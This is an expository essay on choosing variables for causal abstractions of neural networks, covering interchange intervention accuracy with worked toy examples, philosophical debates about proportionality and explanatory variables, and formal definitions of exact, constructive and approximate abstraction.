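# Choosing which variables a causal abstraction of a neural network should keep

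## What it means to keep or drop a variable

A causal abstraction of a neural network is a small causal model used to explain the network's behaviour. It has a handful of variables, each matched to some part of a network that may contain billions of interacting numbers, and a rule for how the variables combine. The model counts as an abstraction when changing one of its variables has the same effect as making the matching change inside the network. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how a network's internal computations produce its behaviour, use causal abstractions to turn a guess about a network's algorithm into a claim that an experiment can refute. Any such model leaves out most of the network, so whoever builds it has to choose which variables to keep and defend that choice.

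### Activations and causal models

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer is made up of units, or neurons, and each unit computes one number, its activation, from the numbers in the layer before. The activations of a layer with 1,000 units can be pictured as a point in a 1,000-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a fixed mixture of units, so moving along it raises some activations and lowers others in set proportions.

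Transformers, the design behind current language models, keep a separate list of numbers for each position in a text. This list, called the residual stream, starts as an encoding of the word or word fragment at that position (Barez, Wu and colleagues, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). Each layer computes an output from the stream and adds it back, so at any depth the stream is the starting encoding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, so many researchers look for a concept along a direction rather than in one neuron.

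A causal model is a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a rule that determines its value from the values of other variables. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, apply this definition to circuits, programs and neural networks. The network is the low-level model, whose variables are activations and whose rules are the network's arithmetic. The smaller model proposed as an explanation is the high-level model. An intervention on either model overrides a variable's rule, holds the variable at a chosen value, and leaves the other rules unchanged. Researchers can intervene on any activation in a network exactly and as often as they like, which they cannot do with the variables of a brain or an economy.

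### A network that adds three numbers

In a blog introduction to the method, the Stanford AI Lab imagines a network that takes in three numbers, x, y and z, and always returns the correct sum. The network might add x and y first and then add z, or it might start with y and z and then add x. Each possibility is a high-level model with its own inner variable, S = x + y in the first and T = y + z in the second. Both models return the correct sum on every input, so comparing inputs and outputs cannot distinguish them.

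An interchange intervention can distinguish the two high-level models. The researcher picks two inputs, a base and a source, runs the network on the base, and replaces the activation at one chosen place with its value on the source. Suppose the base is [1, 3, 5] and the source is [4, 5, 6], with ordinary sums of 9 and 15. In the first model, the swap changes S from 4 to 9 and leaves the third number at 5, so the model predicts 14. In the second, the swap changes T from 8 to 11 and leaves the first number at 1, so the model predicts 12. The researcher then makes the swap in the network at the place hypothesized to represent S. An output of 14 supports the first hypothesis about that place. An output of 9 would mean that the place made no difference for this pair, and 15 would suggest that it held the whole sum.

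One pair settles little. With these two inputs, a place that carried only the first number would also yield 12 (4 + 3 + 5), exactly as the sum of the last two does. Change the source to [4, 5, 7] and the two readings come apart, at 12 and 13. Experimenters therefore run many pairs and count how often network and model agree. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, define the resulting score, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), in this way (the notation is slightly simplified):

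$$\mathrm{IIA}=\frac{1}{|X|^{2}}\sum_{b,\,s\,\in X}\mathbf{1}\Big[\,H_{V\leftarrow s}(b)=\kappa\big(N_{\Pi(V)\leftarrow s}(b)\big)\Big]$$

X is the set of inputs, b is a base input and s is a source input. In the bracket, the left side of the equality is the output of the high-level model H on the base when the variable V takes its source value. The right side is the output of the network N on the base when the activations that represent V take their source values. The alignment map Π specifies which part or direction of the activations represents V, and κ translates the network's output into the high-level model's terms, for example by picking the most probable class. The bracket equals 1 when the outputs agree and 0 otherwise. A large network has too many possible pairs of base and source inputs to try, so researchers usually estimate the score from a random sample.

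Suppose the inputs are digits from 0 to 9, and the network adds the last two first and stores the result where the researcher expects the sum of the first two. Its ordinary accuracy is 100%. After a swap, though, its output matches the output of the researcher's model only when x − z is the same in base and source, which is true of 67,000 of the million ordered pairs of inputs, so the IIA is 6.7%. If the researcher had paired each input only with itself, the IIA would have been 100%, because IIA on such pairs is the same as ordinary accuracy, as Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) note in *Causal Abstraction*.

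A low score does not always mean the algorithm is wrong. The 2022 paper on IIA also describes a toy network that computes whether two inputs are both true. It has two hidden units. Each is supposed to carry one input but also picks up a trace of the other. With true as 1 and false as 0, the first unit holds 0.45a + 0.05b and the second holds 0.05a + 0.5b. The network outputs "true" when their total exceeds 1, and it is right on all four inputs. If we copy the first unit's value from a run on (true, false) into a run on (true, true), the high-level model still predicts "true", because the first input is true in both. But the network's total falls from 1.05 to exactly 1.00, so it outputs "false". Six of the 32 possible tests fail in this way, which gives an IIA of 81.25%. They fail because the network relies on the trace of the other input in each unit, which the high-level model leaves out.

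A high-level model that keeps only an input and an output has no inner variable, so a swap in the middle of the network has no counterpart in it. The model therefore makes no prediction about the result and cannot fail the test. The Stanford AI Lab points out that explanation methods which look only at inputs and outputs correspond to such two-variable models. These models can correctly describe what a network does without describing how it does it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make the same distinction in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025). In their terms, behavioural faithfulness requires the explanation and the network to produce the same outputs, and explanatory faithfulness also requires the steps in between to match.

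### The first tests on language models

Researchers developed the method on language models that are small and old by present standards. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, studied networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Their test sentences came from templates full of quantifiers, negations and modifiers, and a logical procedure generated the correct labels. The procedure works up a tree, comparing the two sentences' nouns and adjectives, then their noun phrases, then their verb phrases, and finally the whole sentences. A version of BERT, a transformer that the researchers trained further on this task, labelled 88.5% of the hardest test set correctly, compared with 46.3% for an LSTM, an older design that reads text word by word. This raised the question of whether BERT did well because it had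 learned something like the tree.

For each node of the tree above the individual words, the researchers wrote a separate high-level model that kept only that node's variable, such as the relation between the two object noun phrases, and dropped the others. They then tested a limited set of locations in the network that might represent the variable. For each location, they took 1,000 examples that the network had labelled correctly and ran the swap on all one million ordered pairs. They did not expect perfect agreement, so they searched for the largest set of examples within which every swap, in both directions, gave the predicted answer.

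For almost every node, BERT had a sizeable set of examples on which the explanation held, while the LSTM's sets were much smaller. The relation between the object noun phrases, for instance, fitted best at the fourth layer, above the adjective in the first sentence. BERT had only partly realised the proposed structure, because the explanation holds only on the examples in the set, and the LSTM had not realised it. The measure is generous in that the researchers picked out the agreeing examples after running the tests, but strict in that a single failed swap is enough to keep two examples apart.

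In a side experiment in the same study, Geiger and colleagues used probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a quantity from the activations. The probes found the noun-phrase relation at nearly every location tested, but the swaps showed that the network used it at only a few of those locations to produce the answer. The presence of information at a location is therefore weak grounds for matching a variable to that location.

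In much of the later work, researchers still propose a model first and then test it. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) describes this as hypothesis testing and proves that, under certain conditions, an algorithm can recover the high-level variables without anyone proposing them first.

### What the choice of variables includes

To choose variables is to make several decisions at once, and a failed swap does not reveal which of them was wrong.

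The researcher has to choose both the quantities to include, such as S or T in the adder, and how finely to divide each one into values. The second choice also has a large effect on the score. If S records only whether the sum of the first two numbers is odd or even, and the causal model predicts only whether the output is odd or even, then the earlier predictions of 14 and 12 both become "even". Over all pairs of digits, the network that adds the last two numbers first would score 50% against the wrong hypothesis, up from 6.7%. Coarser variables give less specific predictions, which are wrong less often, so IIA scores are hard to compare between models that divide their variables more or less finely.

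The result also depends on where in the network we look for the variable. Suppose the adder has two hidden units, the first holding 0.8S + 0.6z and the second 0.6S − 0.8z, and the output is 1.4 times the first minus 0.2 times the second. This network adds correctly, but neither unit holds S alone. With the same base and source as before, copying the first unit gives an output of 15.44 and copying the second gives 8.56, both far from 14. S lies along a direction, 0.8 of the first unit plus 0.6 of the second, and swapping along that direction alone gives exactly 14. All three swaps test the same quantity in the same network and differ only in the alignment map.

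Geiger and colleagues describe an experiment on a network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects stand in the same relation, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. Researchers did not find the expected variables in any set of units, but found them after rotating the activations with distributed alignment search, a method that learns the rotation. Other researchers choose candidate variables from the network's existing components and connections, called circuits, or from the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that reconstructs activations as a sum of a few learned parts.

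If the alignment map does not use a variable, the high-level model treats it as irrelevant. *Causal Abstraction*, by Geiger and colleagues, puts these variables in a set of "forgotten" variables. It breaks every alignment down into three operations: removing variables, merging several variables into one, and merging the values of a variable. Removing a variable connects its causes directly to its effects.

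A dropped variable can therefore have a large effect on the output. One hidden unit in the Stanford AI Lab's adder might have no effect, and leaving it out would lose nothing. But Geiger, Harding and Icard built a network by hand for the task with two pairs, and their high-level model of it drops a layer that the output depends on. The network has four inputs, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. The model keeps two inner variables, one for whether each pair is alike, and matches each to two units in the first hidden layer. It has no counterpart for the second hidden layer, although the inputs affect the output only through that layer. If someone froze it, the output would be the same for every input. The model can leave this layer out because the layer only processes what the two kept variables already determine. As a result, the model makes no predictions about interventions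 on that layer.

### Simplicity against faithfulness

If the complete network is used as an explanation of itself, no swap can refute it. Geiger and colleagues observe that the causal facts about a deep learning model are, in this sense, already fully known, yet they bring no understanding. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, add that without a demand for simplicity it is unclear why anyone would want a complicated abstraction, since the network is already a causal model. A model with no inner variables is simple but empty. Useful models keep some inner variables and drop others, and each omission relies on a guess about which inputs and interventions will come up.

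The adder shows how such a bet goes wrong. Suppose one place in the network holds the last digit of x + y, and a second holds 10 if that sum reaches ten and 0 if it does not. A researcher who tests only small numbers will match S to the first place and drop the second, which always holds 0 in those tests. The IIA is 100% when the first two digits sum to less than ten in both base and source, but only 50.5% across all digits. With base [1, 3, 5] and source [7, 8, 6], for example, the high-level model predicts 20 and the network returns 10. The network still adds correctly on ordinary inputs, so the researcher could not have found the error from its behaviour alone. Real analyses run the same risk. Barez and colleagues list among the limits of the field that an experiment can confirm one causal pathway and miss others that contribute to the same behaviour.

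The researcher can repair this fault in two ways. One is to match S to both places together, which restores the score but hides the carrying of the ten. The other is to add a variable for the carry to the high-level model, which makes the model longer but describes the network more fully. Both repairs would score 100% on IIA, so IIA can't be used to choose between them.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest aiming for explanations that nobody could simplify further without losing accuracy. This criterion rules out some bad models but leaves many candidates, and neither accuracy nor simplicity has a fixed scale. According to *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026), faithfulness depends on the data or interventions used to measure it, and complexity depends on what the reader already understands.

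Sometimes the less accurate model looks like the better explanation. Geiger, Harding and Icard consider a network that handles the two-pair task almost perfectly but treats one particular unequal pair as equal. A high-level model that included this exception would fit the network exactly, so a researcher ranking models by IIA would always choose it over the version without the exception. They concede that, strictly speaking, the network implements only the version with the exception. But the version without it is simpler, may predict better in general, and is the only one of the two that lets us say the network gives the wrong answer because it has misrepresented the pair.

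## Philosophical arguments about the right variables for an explanation

A car takes a bend too fast and crashes. We can explain the crash by the car's exact speed, 50 mph, or by the fact that it was going faster than 30. Both explanations cite the car's speed as the cause, but the second describes it in less detail. Philosophers of science have long wanted to show that coarser explanations are sometimes better, not just more convenient. Anyone who offers a high-level model of a neural network needs a similar result, because the model replaces a full list of activations with a few coarse variables.

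### What the interventionist account leaves open

Causal abstraction draws on the philosopher James Woodward's interventionist account of causation. On this account, X causes Y if, in some background circumstances, an intervention that changes X would also change Y. Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, stresses that a variable can be anything with at least two possible values, however odd the grouping. An explanation of an event consists of a true causal claim of this kind and the value the cause took. Every event therefore has a huge number of correct explanations, and the account gives no way to choose among them.

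Woodward at first ranked explanations by how many questions they answer about what would have happened if things had been different. By that measure, more detail is always better, and the best explanation of a network would be the network itself. He later added criteria meant to show when a coarser variable gives a better explanation.

The best-known criterion is proportionality, which goes back to an example of Stephen Yablo's. A pigeon that pecks only at red things, and at any shade of red, pecks at a scarlet chip. Scarlet seems too specific as a cause, since the pigeon would also have pecked at a crimson chip. In Woodward's version, a cause is proportional to its effect when changes in the cause correspond to changes in the effect. A variable with the values "red" and "not red" passes this test, but one that lists every shade fails because a change from taupe to cyan makes no difference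 to the pecking.

The adder from the previous section works the same way. If the inputs are digits and z is held fixed, the pair (x, y) has 100 possible values, while S = x + y has 19, one for each possible output. S is therefore proportional to the output. The pair is not, because replacing (3, 5) with (1, 7) changes the pair without changing the output.

A causal relation is more stable if it holds under more changes in background conditions. The link between S and the output is stable if it holds for every z, and less stable if it holds only when z is small.

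Woodward's third criterion, conditional irrelevance, bears most directly on what a model may drop. A lower-level detail is irrelevant, given a higher-level variable, if changing the detail while holding the variable fixed does not change the effect. In the adder, once S is 8 it makes no difference whether the first two numbers were 3 and 5 or 1 and 7. In the toy network that computes whether two inputs are both true, the condition fails because the trace of the second input in the first hidden unit can flip the output. Interchange interventions can test for conditional irrelevance. When base and source have the same value of S, the high-level model predicts no change in the output, so any change shows that the model omits a relevant detail. But conditional irrelevance only permits dropping detail and never requires it. The complete state of the network satisfies the criterion trivially because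 it leaves nothing out.

### Franklin-Hall's objection

Franklin-Hall argues that these criteria do not favour the variables scientists use. For each criterion, she looks for a strange variable that meets it as well as the sensible one does.

She begins with proportionality. Scarlet seems less proportional than red because we take the alternative to be "not scarlet", which includes crimson. But if the variable's values are "scarlet" and "cyan", changing one to the other always changes whether the pigeon pecks, so this variable is exactly as proportional as one with the values "red" and "not red". We can do the same for any event by describing its actual cause in as much detail as we like and choosing, as the second value, an equally detailed state that would have prevented the event. Such a state must exist if the event depended on anything at all. Proportionality alone therefore cannot favour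 the higher level.

The natural repair is to require exhaustivity, meaning that the variable's values must cover every way the effect, or its absence, could come about. A variable with only the values scarlet and cyan leaves out most colours, so this requirement favours red. But the pigeon would also peck if someone gave it food, tickled its chin or stimulated its cerebellum. An exhaustive variable has to include these too, so the recommended explanation becomes that the pigeon saw red or got food or was tickled or had its brain stimulated. Franklin-Hall also gives the example of ecologists, who explain a shortage of rabbits by a boom in foxes. By the combined standard, they should cite a single factor that also includes floods, hunters, rabbit influenza and earthquakes that collapse the warrens. This explanation has hardly any content, since it leaves open which of these things happened.

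Stability might favor a narrower variable. Red chips cause pecking only if there is light and the nerves from the eye are intact, while food may need moving air to carry its smell. The giant variable depends on all these conditions, so it is less stable than red alone, and the best balance might lie somewhere between the two. Franklin-Hall responds by building the conditions into the variable. Its first value becomes "red with enough light and working nerves, or food with enough air", and so on for every complete circumstance in which the pigeon would peck. Its second value covers everything else. The variable is now proportional and exhaustive, and it is as stable as a law of physics because no background conditions remain. But the explanation is now that the pigeon pecked because it was in a situation in which it pecks. Franklin-Hall compares this to Molière's joke about the doctor who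 explains that opium causes sleep through its sleep-inducing power.

All of this concerns explanations with a single cause variable. When one explanation describes the mechanism that another treats as a black box, she takes it as uncontroversial that interventionists must prefer the more detailed one, because it answers more questions. A network and its high-level model usually differ in this second way. For example, only the full description of the hand-built network for comparing two pairs of objects predicts what happens if someone freezes the second hidden layer.

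Franklin-Hall ends by asking for a limit on which variables are candidates for an explanation, and considers two kinds. A metaphysical limit would allow only "natural" properties, but philosophers would probably just copy the list of those from the sciences. John Campbell suggests a practical limit, which is to prefer the variables that we can actually manipulate. Franklin-Hall finds this too centred on humans, because the right explanation would change with the available instruments. Campbell's limit would also exclude very little in a neural network, where researchers can manipulate everything.

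### A reply from exclusive and exhaustive values

McDonald, in *The Proportionality of Common Sense Causal Claims*, defends proportionality by adding conditions that variables must meet before they are compared. A variable's values must be exclusive, so that it takes at most one at a time, and exhaustive, so that it takes at least one. Her sense of "exhaustive" is narrower than Franklin-Hall's. The values must cover every possible state of what the variable describes, such as the chip's colour, but not every way of making a pigeon peck. A variable with the values scarlet and cyan fails because a chip can be olive green, while one with the values red and not-red passes even though it leaves out food and tickling, which can also make a pigeon peck.

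What counts as possible depends on the context. If the chip comes from a factory that makes only scarlet and cyan chips, then those are the only possible colors, and the pigeon would not have pecked if the chip had not been scarlet. McDonald uses the same idea to defend everyday causal claims. Critics object that drinking hemlock cannot be a proportional cause of Socrates' death, since eating the leaves would also have killed him. She answers that people who make the claim treat drinking the hemlock and not drinking it as the only options.

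McDonald's reply deals well with the scarlet and cyan variable, and it exposes an assumption hidden in the pigeon example. It is weaker against the giant variable, whose values, "one of the pecking situations" and "none of them", are also exclusive and exhaustive. She excludes that variable by assuming that the values of one variable are properties of one type belonging to one thing, and by requiring that things which can happen together belong in separate variables. Both rules presuppose that we have already sorted the world into things and types of property. We have done this for chips and colours, but researchers are still trying to find out how to do it for a network's activations.

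McDonald overlooks that red and not-red are also exhaustive in the factory, because every chip is one or the other. The red/not-red and scarlet/cyan variables always match on the factory's chips, so only a chip from somewhere else could show which variable describes the pigeon better. Someone who tests a network on a narrow set of inputs has the same problem.

### Loose mappings and too many representations

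Woodward leaves open which variables an explanation can use, and research on neural networks similarly leaves open which alignment maps it can use. Geiger and colleagues propose that a system implements an algorithm only if the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the system under some translation. A translation redescribes the system in new variables without losing information. Rotating a layer is a simple example. They need translations because trained networks rarely store each variable in its own set of units.

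But translations can go much further than rotations. For example, suppose a circuit decides whether two pairs of objects stand in the same relation. One part, D₁, records whether the first pair is alike. Another, D₂, computes the final answer from all four inputs in one step, and the output copies D₂. No part compares the second pair alone. We can define a new variable, B₂, which is 1 when D₁ and D₂ are equal and 0 when they differ. Checking the four cases shows that B₂ is 1 exactly when the second pair is alike. Replacing D₂ with B₂ loses no information, so the circuit counts as implementing the algorithm that compares each pair and then compares the two results. But this makes interventions awkward. To set "the first pair is alike" to true, we have to fix D₁ at 1 and also replace the rule of D₂ with one that looks only at the second pair.

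The result matters for claims about what a network represents. Geiger and colleagues say that part of a system represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information, and the part can get the property wrong. On their account, what a part represents depends on which algorithm the system implements, so a loose standard for implementation yields too many representations. They conclude that the circuit does represent whether the first pair is alike, but through an operation that rewrites the circuit's rules rather than a set of activations. They also discuss a proof that, with no limit on translations, almost any network that performs a task implements every algorithm for it.

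They think even a contrived translation is good enough if we care only about one precisely specified behaviour, because it gives us real control over the system. Usually, though, we want to predict what the system will do in untested cases. Suppose a child can compare pairs of shapes and pairs of faces. If she uses the general algorithm, she should also be able to compare arrows pointing up and down, provided she can tell them apart. If she fails, whatever she used to compare faces did not represent sameness in general. A contrived translation offers little help with such predictions, because it has little to do with how the system takes in new inputs.

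This is a better reason for limiting variables than either of the two Franklin-Hall considered, because a prediction about new cases can fail, but it doesn't determine which limit to impose. Most researchers allow only linear maps, and in 2025 Geiger and colleagues knew of no causal variable in a pretrained language model that required a non-linear one. But small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences store symbols non-linearly, so linearity is a working assumption that might be false for a particular network.

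### Explanatory virtues

Ayonrinde and Jaburi start from a case in which the choice of variables went wrong. Two research groups studied the same algorithmic task and published seemingly valid explanations of the same model, but the mechanisms they proposed were inconsistent. To compare such explanations, Ayonrinde and Jaburi first set conditions for a mechanistic explanation. It must concern the network rather than the software around it, refer to things that exist in the network, give a causal chain without gaps, and make falsifiable predictions.

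Two of these conditions are hard to apply to the choice of variables. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* argues that a network's success on new data would be a miracle if its internal representations matched nothing in the world. At best, this argument shows that there are real variables to find, but it leaves open whether B₂ is one of them. The demand for a chain without gaps, read strictly, would rule out any high-level model that skips a layer, including the model of the hand-built network.

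The virtues are meant to rank the explanations that meet the conditions. They include accuracy on the data already seen, fruitfulness (success on new data), unification (connecting separate observations) and simplicity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also define what it means for an explanation E to be hard to vary: no small edit to it should increase

$$hv(E)=\log P(x\mid E)-k(E)$$

where x is the data behind the explanation and k measures complexity.

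The formula can be applied to the network that compares pairs correctly except for one pair, which it wrongly treats as equal. Suppose that mentioning the exception adds 20 bits to the high-level model, and that each version assigns 99% probability to its own prediction. Each test of the exceptional pair then gains the longer version log₂(0.99/0.01), or about 6.6 bits, over the shorter one. The shorter version still scores slightly better after three such tests, but the longer one scores better after four. So the formula can settle whether to keep the exception, but the answer depends on how often the tests include that pair.

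It also offers an answer to Franklin-Hall's giant variable. Written out in full, the variable is an endless list of circumstances, which is too complex. If we shorten it to "a situation in which the pigeon pecks", we can't use it to predict anything until we know whether the pigeon would peck. But whether the variable counts as complex depends on how we measure simplicity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi list three measures: the number of entities, the length of the description, and the length of the shortest program that generates the explanation. By the first, the giant variable is as simple as possible, since it is one variable with two values. By the second, it is complex only relative to a vocabulary, since, as Franklin-Hall notes, whether a variable looks like a string of "or"s depends on the language in which we describe it.

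### Does dependence on a purpose make the choice arbitrary?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best explanation depends on who wants it and why. Someone who needs a guarantee about a safety-critical system needs more precision than someone who wants to steer it roughly. The results of automatic methods also depend on the researcher. Researchers who train a sparse autoencoder assume that features are linear and that only a few are active at once, and these assumptions partly determine which features they find.

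A closely related but more radical view is that causal inference can begin only once someone has chosen the variables, so no causal method can justify the choice, which is subjective. For instance, whether obesity causes death has no definite answer until we say how people's weight would change, because surgery, exercise and illness have different effects. Similarly, whether a component makes a language model "truthful" has no definite answer until we say what counts as truthful and how we would change the component.

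The premise is right, and Franklin-Hall's argument supports it, but the conclusion claims too much. Once we specify the change in weight, the effect on mortality is a matter of fact. In the pigeon example, a worker at the paint factory may have reason to speak of scarlet and cyan, and a trainer of red and not-red. Whatever their purposes, neither can explain the pecking by whether the chip is blue or green, because the pigeon ignores that difference. In the adder, a researcher's interest in the sum of the first two numbers does not make a given unit store it. She has to choose the variable, the place and the permitted maps before each test, but the swaps can then prove her wrong, and she can use that result to choose a different variable.

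Deciding whether a variable's name fits requires human judgement. One sensible precaution is to define each variable in plain language, have people check the definition against a sample of cases, and publish the procedure so that others can dispute it. This can show that people agree on what a name such as "truthful" means, but showing that the network uses that distinction requires an intervention.

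Even a precise purpose does not settle the choice when two variables are equally simple and pass every test in the range of inputs that matters. A researcher can then pick either, as long as she does not claim that the network uses one rather than the other. More often, the purpose is too vague to settle the choice. "Understanding the model," for example, does not specify a range of inputs or a tolerable error rate. Until someone specifies both, two researchers can defend different variables without disagreeing about any fact.

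## Formal definitions of an adequate abstraction

A formal definition of causal abstraction has to specify which interventions count and how much disagreement between network and explanation is tolerable, since a vague purpose leaves both open. Most definitions require that intervening on the network and then translating the result into the high-level model's terms gives the same result as translating the intervention first and then carrying it out on the high-level model.

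### Intervening and translating

The condition needs two maps. One of them, τ, turns a complete state of the network, meaning the value of every activation, into a state of the high-level model. The other, ω, turns an intervention on the network into an intervention on the high-level model. In slightly simplified notation, Geiger and colleagues write the condition as

$$\tau\big(\mathrm{state}(N_i)\big)=\mathrm{state}\big(H_{\omega(i)}\big)\quad\text{for every allowed intervention } i$$

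N_i is the network under intervention i, and H_{ω(i)} is the high-level model under the translated intervention ω(i). An intervention includes the choice of input.

In the adder, i might be the earlier swap of S, with base [1, 3, 5] and source [4, 5, 6]. If we intervene first, we get a list of activations, which τ should translate into S = 9 and an output of 14. If we translate first, i becomes an instruction to set S to 9, and the high-level model returns 9 + 5 = 14.

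This condition is stricter than requiring perfect IIA, because it compares every retained variable, while IIA compares only outputs. Suppose that in the high-level model A affects B and B affects the output. A swap on A must also change B in the predicted way. A network that computes the output from A by a route that bypasses B could pass every output test for A and still violate the condition.

*Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) introduced the condition for models with random noise, where both routes must lead to the same probability distribution. It calls a high-level model that meets this condition an exact transformation of the low-level one. Its motivating example of a badly chosen variable is total cholesterol. Researchers once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, but some experiments found that raising it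 increased the disease and others found the opposite. It combines LDL, which raises the risk, and HDL, which lowers it. Two diets can therefore raise total cholesterol by the same amount and have opposite effects, so raising it has no single effect that a high-level model could predict.

Each model in this framework comes with a list of allowed interventions. Rubenstein and colleagues describe a room with a window and two light bulbs, in which we can't reach the switch but can remove the bulbs. The list then includes removing one or both bulbs, but not turning one on. Every intervention on the high-level list must be the translation, under the map ω, of an allowed low-level intervention. The map must also preserve order. If one low-level intervention extends another, as removing both bulbs extends removing one, their translations must be ordered the same way. Exact transformations can be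 chained, so a researcher can simplify a system in several steps and check each step separately.

### From exact to constructive abstraction

Beckers and Halpern (2018) argue in *Abstracting Causal Models* that exact transformation is too permissive. Two unrelated causal models can be exact transformations of each other if the background conditions of each are fixed and the only intervention allowed is doing nothing. Each model then has only one state that ever occurs, so the condition holds in either direction if τ sends every state of one model to the state that occurs in the other. More generally, the definition places almost no constraint on the high-level model when there are few background conditions and few interventions.

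Their first repair, called a uniform transformation, requires that the condition can be met for every probability distribution over the background conditions. This excludes the pair of unrelated models, but a badly chosen ω can still hide a causal difference. Suppose X₂ copies X₁ in one model, and the two variables are independent in another. In the first model we may set only X₁, and in the second we may only set both variables at once, to the same value. If ω matches "set X₁ to 0" with "set both to 0", the results always agree, although X₁ causes X₂ only in the first model.

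Beckers and Halpern therefore derive ω from τ, so that researchers can't choose it separately. To translate a low-level intervention, we translate every low-level state compatible with it. If the resulting set is exactly the set of high-level states compatible with some high-level intervention, that intervention is the translation. Otherwise, the low-level intervention has no translation. In their example, 99 voters are split into three groups of 33, and the high-level model keeps only each group's total of "yes" votes. Fixing one person's vote as "yes" leaves that group's total anywhere from 1 to 33, so it corresponds to no intervention on the total, whereas fixing all 33 votes in the group corresponds to setting its total.

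They also require τ to reach every state of the high-level model. Without this rule, someone could add a switch to the high-level model that is always on in practice and invent any behaviour for when it is off. A model that satisfies these requirements is a τ-abstraction. It is a strong τ-abstraction if, in addition, every possible high-level intervention has a low-level counterpart and the two models agree on all interventions that τ can translate.

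Constructive abstraction also requires that the low-level variables can be divided into non-overlapping groups, one for each high-level variable, plus a group of leftovers that the high-level model omits. The value of each high-level variable must depend only on its own group. Beckers and Halpern expect this version to be the most useful in practice, and *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) describes it as central and perhaps paradigmatic. Other definitions exist. *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (2024), for instance, starts from probabilities and causal effects instead of equations, and needs no separate map between interventions.

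Some sensible high-level variables fail the test of non-overlapping groups. A falling object's kinetic energy depends on its mass and velocity, and its potential energy on its mass and height, so changing the mass alone changes both energies without setting either to a definite value. Beckers and Halpern still accept the two energies as a τ-abstraction if the allowed interventions set mass, velocity and height together.

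Overlap can also be a reason to choose different variables. In another of their examples, a 100 × 100 grid of black and white pixels, one variable counts the black pixels in the upper half and another counts those in the left half. The halves share 2,500 pixels, so the two counts cannot be set independently. For example, if the upper half is entirely black, the left half must contain at least 2,500 black pixels. A single variable that counts the black pixels in the combined area avoids this problem and gives a strong abstraction.

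Neural networks often have overlapping groups of this kind, so Geiger and colleagues translate the network, for example by rotating a layer, before dividing it into groups. Whether a model counts as a constructive abstraction then depends on which translations they allow.

### Removing variables, merging variables and merging values

Geiger and colleagues illustrate removing variables, merging variables and merging values with a small network that returns the larger of two positive numbers, a and b. Its three hidden units hold a − b, b − a and a + b, with negative values replaced by 0. The output is half their total, so for the inputs 7 and 3 the units hold 4, 0 and 10, and the network returns 7.

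To simplify the network, we first remove the unit that holds a + b and let the output use a and b directly. We then merge the two remaining units into one variable, whose values are pairs such as (4, 0). Finally, we merge the values of this variable until it records only whether a ≥ b. The resulting model checks which input is larger and returns it, which is how most people would describe the task.

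Geiger and colleagues present every step as an exact abstraction, but the last step is exact only if we intervene on just the inputs. Suppose we copy the pair (4, 0) from a run on 7 and 3 into a run on 1 and 2. In the high-level model, this sets the variable to "a is larger", so the model returns a, which is 1. The network takes half of 4 + 0 + 3 and returns 3.5. The merge treats (4, 0) and (1, 0) as the same value because both indicate that a is larger, but the network also uses how much larger a is.

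As Woodward's conditional irrelevance suggests, we may merge two values of a variable only if they have the same effects on everything else in the high-level model. Suppose a variable S takes whole-number values from 0 to 3, and the output is 1 when S is at least 2 and 0 otherwise. Grouping the values as {0, 1} and {2, 3} works because both values in each group give the same output. Grouping them as odd and even fails because 0 and 2 are both even but give different outputs, so "set S to an even number" has no definite result.

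*Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2025) calls this rule the abstract invariance condition. It requires merged values to have the same effects in every background condition. If the output were 1 whenever S + z is at least 2, where z is 0 or 1, then merging S = 0 and S = 1 would no longer work, since they give different outputs when z = 1. A researcher who tested only inputs with z = 0 would miss this. *Comparing Causal Frameworks* (2023) applies the same rule to medical treatments, where several treatment levels may be merged as long as each individual would have the same outcome under all of them.

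The rule also allows coarser inner variables when the model predicts a coarser output. In the adder, S = 4 and S = 8 lead to different sums, so we may not merge them if the model predicts the sum. We may merge them if it predicts only whether the sum is odd or even.

### Approximate abstraction

Few interesting high-level models satisfy the condition exactly. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) discusses a climate model in which a few variables summarise detailed maps of wind and sea temperature over the equatorial Pacific. One state of the temperature variable corresponds to El Niño. The summary is useful for predicting how wind affects temperature, but only roughly. Real gases also follow the ideal gas law only approximately.

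Beckers and colleagues measure the distance between the results of the two routes instead of requiring the results to be equal. A high-level model is a τ-α-approximate abstraction if this distance is at most α for every intervention and background condition. When α is 0, the definition is the same as τ-abstraction. They leave the choice of distance open because it depends on the researcher's purpose. For example, a researcher who wants to predict people's height but not their gender can give errors about gender a weight of zero.

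The result also depends heavily on how we combine the errors. Let e(i) be the distance between the two results for intervention i, and P(i) the probability that a test uses that intervention. The mean and worst-case errors are

$$e_{\text{mean}}=\sum_i P(i)\,e(i),\qquad e_{\text{worst}}=\max_i\, e(i)$$

Suppose the error for each intervention is 1 when the network and the causal model disagree and 0 when they agree. If they disagree on 2% of interventions, the mean error is 0.02 and the worst-case error is 1. When the error is based only on outputs, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 1 minus the mean error, or 98%.

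Errors of different sizes add another complication. Geiger and colleagues give the example of a model that rounds numbers down to a multiple of ten before adding them. It goes wrong whenever the last digits sum to ten or more. For 17 + 15, it returns 20 instead of 30, the true sum rounded down. This happens for 45 of the 100 pairs of last digits. Each error is 10, so the mean error is 4.5 if all pairs are equally likely. We could then accurately describe the model as wrong 45% of the time, wrong by 4.5 on average, or wrong by at most 10.

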